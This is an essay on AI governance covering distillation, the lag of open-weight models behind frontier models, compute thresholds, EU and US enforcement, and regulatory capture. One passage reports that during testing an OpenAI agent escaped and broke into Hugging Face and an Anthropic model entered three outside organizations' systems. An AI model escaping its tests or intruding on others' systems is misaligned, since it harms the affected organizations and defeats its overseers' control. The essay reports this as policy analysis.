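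When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander" (PC Gamer). But in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competitors.

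People also disagree about how much of the catching up distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, partly to make up for restrictions on chips. Lambert thinks the simplest explanation for GLM-5.3's success is that Z.ai is very good at its work (Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*).

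Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it used less than a tenth of the training compute. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, progress between the two releases explains a factor of about 1.6, which leaves a factor of about seven unexplained. Distillation could explain part of it, as could good engineering or training towards the benchmarks. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, so the factor of seven may be wrong.

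If each of the 16 million copied exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the text that the open project Marin planned to train on. Distilled answers therefore can't replace most of a model's training text, but they could still be very useful in the last stages of training, when a developer teaches the model to reason and use tools. This fits Mowshowitz's impression that Kimi K3 was "somewhat distilled", and closer to the frontier in its later training than in its earlier training.

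If distillation matters a lot, the leading developers have some influence over the lag, since they can close suspicious accounts or keep their best models private. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that models built through distillation may not keep up as companies get better at detecting it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

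Hacking ability seemed slower to spread beyond the leading developers, but only for a while. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, might be a reason. Leading companies' models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave few answers to copy. But on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in July, and K3.1 Pro solved 81% in October.

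### When the same result runs at home

Falling costs are the slowest route but the hardest to block. At the rates given earlier for chips and algorithms, the cost of a given training result falls by about three-quarters each year. The price of using a model can fall much faster. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. In another comparison, the price fell only from $15.17 for Opus 4.6 to $6.12 for GLM-5.2 four months later, so the saving depends a lot on which companies' prices one compares.

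In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from at most a year earlier. Its later scores suggest that this still held in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026, compared with 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about a year earlier. At four bits per parameter, the smaller model's weights take up about 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. Epoch's comparisons rely mostly on public benchmarks, so the lag is probably longer on private ones.

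The best open-weight models are far too large for such a card. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, which at four bits each would fill the memory of more than 60 cards. A company with a rack of servers can therefore run a model close to the frontier after about half a year, while a household must wait for a much smaller model to match it or pay somebody else to run the large one.

### Who pays for open models

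The first widely copied model of this kind was leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan, and Meta had no way to get them back. That July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. A thief or a careless employee could leak a frontier model too, but nearly all the open-weight models people use today come from companies that chose to publish them.

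These companies give away models that are very expensive to develop, so they have to earn money from something else. Amazon rents out computers, so a customer who gets Ergo for free may still pay Amazon to run it. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that Amazon has optimized Ergo for its own chips, and *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a mode on Amazon's newest chips that is about five times as fast as its standard service. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, and it has backed Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion to build an American open frontier model (State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*). Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5 for almost two weeks before the weights were due.

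Governments have their own reasons to support open models. State of AI argues that an open model draws foreign developers towards the tools and standards of the country that made it, and the US government's AI Action Plan calls such models strategically valuable.

Any of these motives could weaken. If each new generation costs several times as much to train as the last, a company may not recover the money from a model that its competitors can host more cheaply. Some companies have already become more selective about what they publish. Alibaba published a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters in July 2025, but according to Epoch AI's records it offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026. Amazon's comparison includes an open version, Muse Spark Open, but it scored only 28.1 on AI SWE. The Chinese or US government could also restrict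 publication. But the supply of open models would end only if nearly every capable developer stopped publishing them, because everyone can use a model that a single developer has published.

Many users of open-weight models also rely on a company to run the models. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. A government could give orders to Fireworks, though its customers could move to another host or buy their own servers.

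### Whether to restrict publication now

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander doubts that open weights can last but wouldn't campaign to ban them. He argues that only an open model can be the user's own property, rather than something a company lends on its own terms. He also thinks open models' lag behind the leading ones limits the danger of an AI takeover. If the leading companies learn to make their own AI safe, their models will have about six months to help people prepare before open models catch up.

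Alexander argues that governments rarely act on warnings about misuse but react strongly to small disasters. He predicts that criminals with open models will do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments will then step in. He expects the same pattern with bioterrorism, since most attacks so far have killed nobody, and AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The first deaths would cause a panic long before anyone could wipe out a town. He grants that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning, because attacks are so rare and AI is progressing so fast.

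Another weakness in his argument is that a ban after the first disaster can stop the next release but can't recall the models already on people's machines. Waiting is safe only if none of those models can cause a much larger disaster than the first one. On Moonshot's own test, its later model was more than twice as good at exploiting software flaws as the one it released three months earlier, and a legislature would struggle to pass any law in that time.

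Alexander is also less worried than he was in 2016 because people can now use an open model but lack the compute to improve on it. That is mostly true of households. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more late-stage training, so another company with enough chips could have started from K3's published weights and done something similar. Moonshot says it left hacking material out of that training to limit misuse. This reduced the model's hacking ability only a little. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

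People disagree about whether open models help defenders enough to make up for this. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that what stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about their own examples, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work within hours and most hospitals don't.

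### What each view predicts

If frontier AI stays in few hands, the lag on private tests of long tasks should grow from months to years. That could happen if developers stopped publishing their best weights, or if distillation turned out to explain most of the catching up and the leaders prevented it. If advanced AI spreads to everyone, the lag on those tests should shrink to weeks, and the models that catch up should come from several developers with far less compute than the leaders. A lag that stays between about four and ten months, with models that run on home computers some way further behind, would support the view that leaders stay ahead while each capability spreads later.

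The third pattern fits best so far. If an open-weight model matches Fable 5.2's score of 72.6 on Amazon's longest tasks by the middle of 2027, the pattern will have held for another round. If the best open model is still near Ergo's 20.5 by then, the lag will have been much longer than the public benchmarks indicated.

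## Whether concentration is enough to make AI governable

For the few months before an open-weight model catches up, rules that bind about ten companies cover nearly everyone who has a new capability. That helps only if a government knows who the developers are, has jurisdiction over them, and can see what they are doing, including with models they haven't released. It also needs the staff, powers and political will to act on what it sees.

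Governments can find and watch AI developers more easily when there are few of them. But concentration does not bring a foreign company under a country's law, and it can make a government less willing to act, because a company that dominates an important industry has money and allies and can threaten to leave.

### Electricity, cryptocurrency and printed guns

In 1898 Samuel Insull told a convention of electricity companies that they should ask for regulation. A state commission would set their prices at cost plus a reasonable profit, and in return each company would get a monopoly in its territory. New York and Wisconsin gave commissions authority over electricity companies in 1907, and most other states followed within about a decade. The companies were easy to regulate in some ways, because everyone could see their wires and the companies couldn't move their power stations to another state.

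They also had good reason to befriend the regulators. In 1926 Frank Smith, the chairman of the Illinois commission that regulated Insull's companies, ran for the US Senate, and Insull gave his campaign at least $125,000. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him. By then Insull controlled utilities in many states through holding companies, which owned shares in the companies that owned the utilities. A state commission could inspect the local utility's accounts but had little power over a holding company based elsewhere. Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932 and cost hundreds of thousands of investors their savings. Congress didn't bring such companies under federal regulation until 1935, 28 years after the first commissions started work.

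Governments have regulated cryptocurrency mainly through the companies that people use to access it. Exchanges in most rich countries must identify their customers. In 2023 Binance, the largest exchange, pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking anti-money-laundering rules and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. A 2025 American law requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

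Tornado Cash had no such company at its centre. It is a program on Ethereum that pools many people's coins and pays them out to new addresses, so outsiders can't easily tell whose money went where. North Korean hackers were among its users, and the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Its website went offline, Circle froze the stablecoins at the sanctioned addresses, and Infura and Alchemy stopped relaying requests to it. But two years earlier the developers had given up the ability to change the program, so it kept running for anyone who could reach Ethereum another way, and use fell sharply but never stopped.

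In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction code that nobody can own or control, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March. Prosecutors had more success against the program's developers. A Dutch court convicted one in 2024, and an American jury convicted another in 2025 but couldn't agree on the most serious charges. The authorities could punish developers and frighten off many users, but they couldn't shut down the program.

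People who print guns at home are harder to find than cryptocurrency exchanges, so lawmakers have tried to regulate the instructions, parts and printers they use. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone without a manufacturer's licence. A federal rule from 2022, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, treats some kits of unfinished parts as firearms, so sellers have to mark them with serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. In early 2026 New York's governor proposed requiring 3D printers sold in the state to have software that blocks the printing of gun parts, and legislators in California and Washington state introduced similar bills.

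A rule about 3D printers would apply to few companies, since four Chinese manufacturers ship nearly nine in ten of the cheaper models. But it would not affect the millions of printers people already own. Software meant to recognize gun parts will also miss some and block some harmless objects. Gun design files are even harder to control, because people can copy them as easily as songs.

### What the European Union can do

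The European Union has broad powers over the companies that build general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce risks, and have it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. On revenue of $30 billion, the annual rate Anthropic had reached by the end of March, the maximum fine would be $900 million, about what OpenAI planned to spend on compute every week of 2026.

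Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office should at least know who they are. The office first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports.

Two incidents that summer gave the Office a harder case. During tests, an OpenAI agent escaped and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews account in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that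 month or in January, but its spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, which is about how long an open-weight model takes to catch up with the leaders by Epoch AI's measure.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption protects testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers would be weakest over the models that companies are still testing, which are often their most capable.

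The AI Office is also small. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and employees of AI companies can report violations to it confidentially (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

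More staff wouldn't solve the political problem. The leading Western developers are American, and the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, according to Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament interviewed in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The administration had reacted that way when the Commission enforced its rules on digital markets. A European regulator must therefore be willing to risk a trade dispute each time it acts against one of these companies.

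### An American order and a leaked bill

The US government has acted much faster, but with less legal basis. On the afternoon of June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline the same day. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the order as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let the government vet such models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agreed.

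One order to one company cut off every user of Fable 5, which shows that concentration makes enforcement quick. But Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the national security concern, and argued that the power to block a model should rest on a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. After about two weeks, the government lifted the controls and access returned (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government could clearly control Fable 5, but it had no public rule for doing so, and governing AI requires one.

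In October Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Independent evaluators would test companies' models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their tests. The companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would bar companies from paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, unless someone else assigned evaluators to companies.

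Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and argues that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The June order supports this, since the government didn't have to show that anyone was likely to die. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, and called it "a very bad sign" that Anthropic would offer such a bill as a template, since this suggests the company would accept a compromise that Mowshowitz would not. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite part of the draft (Stanciuc,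 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Some of this is a reasonable response to what happened in June. A company that lost its best product for two weeks without a clear explanation would want the law to say when the government may do that. It would also want those conditions to be strict, and legislators without their own experts may struggle to tell whether they are too strict.

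### What a compute threshold counts

A law has to identify the models it covers, preferably before anyone finishes building them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. An American executive order from 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but California's law on frontier models uses the same figure. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations to train and Grok 4 roughly 5×10²⁶. The 535-billion-parameter model from Marin, an open project, falls below both thresholds at 2.7×10²⁴.

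A fixed compute threshold goes out of date for two reasons. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering that capability. But the largest training runs also keep growing, so the threshold would have to rise to cover only the leading developers. The table uses the annual rates from earlier sections, a 2.8-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency and a fivefold increase in frontier training compute.

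| Years after the law sets its threshold | Threshold that covers the same capability | Threshold that covers only the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.6×10²⁴ | 5×10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.3×10²⁴ | 2.5×10²⁶ |
| 3 | 4.6×10²³ | 1.3×10²⁷ |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,700, so legislators have to choose between them. The lower one would cover more and more developers, as Toner warned. But the figures in the middle column probably fall too fast, because small developers don't get the full benefit of better algorithms. Covenant-72B, for example, only roughly matched a 2023 model that had used less than twice as much compute.

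Compute used after training is a separate problem. A reasoning model can use a thousand tokens on a question or a million, and the longer attempt may solve problems that the shorter one can't. None of that compute counts towards a threshold on training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that training thresholds would therefore miss an important source of new capabilities, and that many more companies might reach the frontier once success stopped depending on ever-larger training runs.

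Caputo wrote this in January 2025, when some researchers thought that larger training runs were no longer producing worthwhile improvements. Developers have kept enlarging them since, and not many new companies have reached the frontier. The objection to the measure still stands, but it is less serious in Europe, where the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. The threshold then mainly helps officials decide which models to examine first.

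Some dangerous systems need hardly any compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 chip. The paper proposes defining danger by a system's intended use and capabilities, and testing for it with regularly updated benchmarks. That would be a better guide to danger than a count of operations, but officials can only test a model once it exists and they have access to it. A developer usually knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a regulator probably needs both benchmarks and compute counts.

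### Export controls and Chinese developers

The United States can't inspect Chinese laboratories, so it has tried to limit what they can buy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published rules that would have restricted exports of advanced chips and some model weights to most of the world. Within four months it said it would withdraw them because they would burden industry and harm diplomatic relations. That December the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

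Gupta and Reddie blame these reversals on the lack of an agreed definition of the harm the controls were meant to prevent. Without a test of whether a sale would increase that harm, the argument became a trade negotiation. A better definition would have made the decision easier to criticize, though an administration that wanted the sales could presumably have overruled it. Whatever the cause, the chip supply stayed concentrated throughout, but the policy that relied on this concentration changed twice in a year.

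European law applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU, because the Commission's powers don't depend on where a company has its headquarters (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a developer that only publishes weights may have no European revenue to lose, unlike one with customers there. Even if it withdraws a model after a complaint, Europeans who downloaded the model will still have their copies.

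The Chinese government could control these developers much more directly, because they are few and well known and need its permission to offer many services at home. So the world's frontier developers are mostly within reach of either Washington or Beijing, and neither government can regulate the other's companies. An agreement between the two is easier to imagine than one among fifty countries, but either can make the other's strict rules much less useful by not matching them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Brussels is interested in a global deal on AI now that the American midterm elections are over.

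### Capture, and power over self-government

A regulator that supervises ten companies depends on them for much of what it knows. They own the models, employ most of the people who understand them and control outside testers' access. Gupta and Reddie argue that this lets the largest companies influence which risks officials take seriously and which kinds of oversight seem feasible. Rules can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford reporting and secure facilities more easily than small laboratories can. Insull similarly wanted regulation because it came with an exclusive territory.

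Concentration itself makes regulatory capture a problem, though not an inevitable one. Nobody has shown that capture explains the AI Office's slow start, which a small staff and an unclear law explain well enough. A government can reduce capture by paying for its own evaluators, publishing their findings and stopping officials from moving straight into jobs at the companies they supervised.

A more serious objection is that a government might supervise concentrated AI effectively and use it against its own citizens. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, clerks and police officers, who could refuse an unjust order. If AI systems come to do much of that work, a ruler may need only the cooperation of a few companies, or of whoever controls them. Licensing could make this worse, because a government that decides who may train a model can reward its friends.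 Officials shut off Fable 5 in an afternoon, and they could use the same control to shut off a model that helped their opponents.

In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers tries to address this danger without handing AI over to small communities. Chalmers thinks activists who want community-owned AI haven't explained who belongs to the community, who would pay for the computers, or how to stop an organized minority from taking over the meetings. Chalmers instead draws on the American federalists, who divided power so that no institution had authority over everything, and on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations have long allocated the water in their own canals, while a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between them.

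Under this approach, institutions that know the work would make most decisions about how AI is used. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe AI tools, an insurer could charge those practices more for coverage, and a public purchasing office could decline to buy the tools. National governments, alone or together, would handle the few problems that need action at that level, such as securing the weights of frontier models. AI companies would have to satisfy many authorities, which are harder to capture than one.

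A reader of the essay objected that people who share a fishery want the fish to survive, whereas taxi drivers might call a driverless car unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Chalmers also concedes that none of these bodies can change the fact that a handful of companies make the best models. A hospital's insurer has no say over what an AI company does in its own tests, which is where this summer's break-ins started. The proposal would spread out power over how people use AI, but the companies developing it would still need a regulator.

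Spreading out the models themselves would protect people from a monopoly, or from a government that controlled one, but it wouldn't make anyone more accountable. Someone whose stolen money went through Tornado Cash could not get it back from the program, and a person harmed with a downloaded model may never learn who ran it. Someone harmed through a company's service can at least complain to the company, sue it or ask a regulator to step in. This helps only where courts and regulators are independent enough to act, so the case for keeping AI concentrated is much weaker in countries where they aren't.

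### Measures that need few developers

Audits depend on there being few developers, because skilled auditors are scarce. With 40 safety staff, the AI Office could assign four people to each of ten developers, but if there were a thousand developers, each person would have to supervise 25. Licensing faces the same shortage, and a single unlicensed developer can undermine it by publishing weights that everyone else can use.

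A pause in training depends on concentration most of all. Suppose it works only if every developer stops, and each has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them comply is about 60% with 10 developers (0.95¹⁰) and 0.6% with 100. Real developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and a cheat who starts well behind the leaders does less damage at first. But the calculation helps explain why supporters of a pause care so much about how many companies could break it.

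Defensive preparation, such as patching software or screening DNA orders, works no matter how many people have the model. Early electrical wiring is a precedent. It was dangerous and ended up in millions of buildings with different owners, but insurers could make it safer without limiting who could have it. New York's fire insurers published installation rules in 1881, and insurers charged less to cover buildings that followed such rules.

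Liability for use doesn't need concentration either, as long as the authorities can find the person responsible. A court can punish someone who uses AI to commit fraud whether the model ran on a company's servers or on a laptop. The evidence is likely to be better if it ran on a company's servers, because the company may have kept records of the customer's requests. But liability is little use against someone who is anonymous, lives beyond the court's reach or has caused more damage than they could pay for. For harms that large, a government has to rely on preparing for them or on stopping the developer before it publishes the model.
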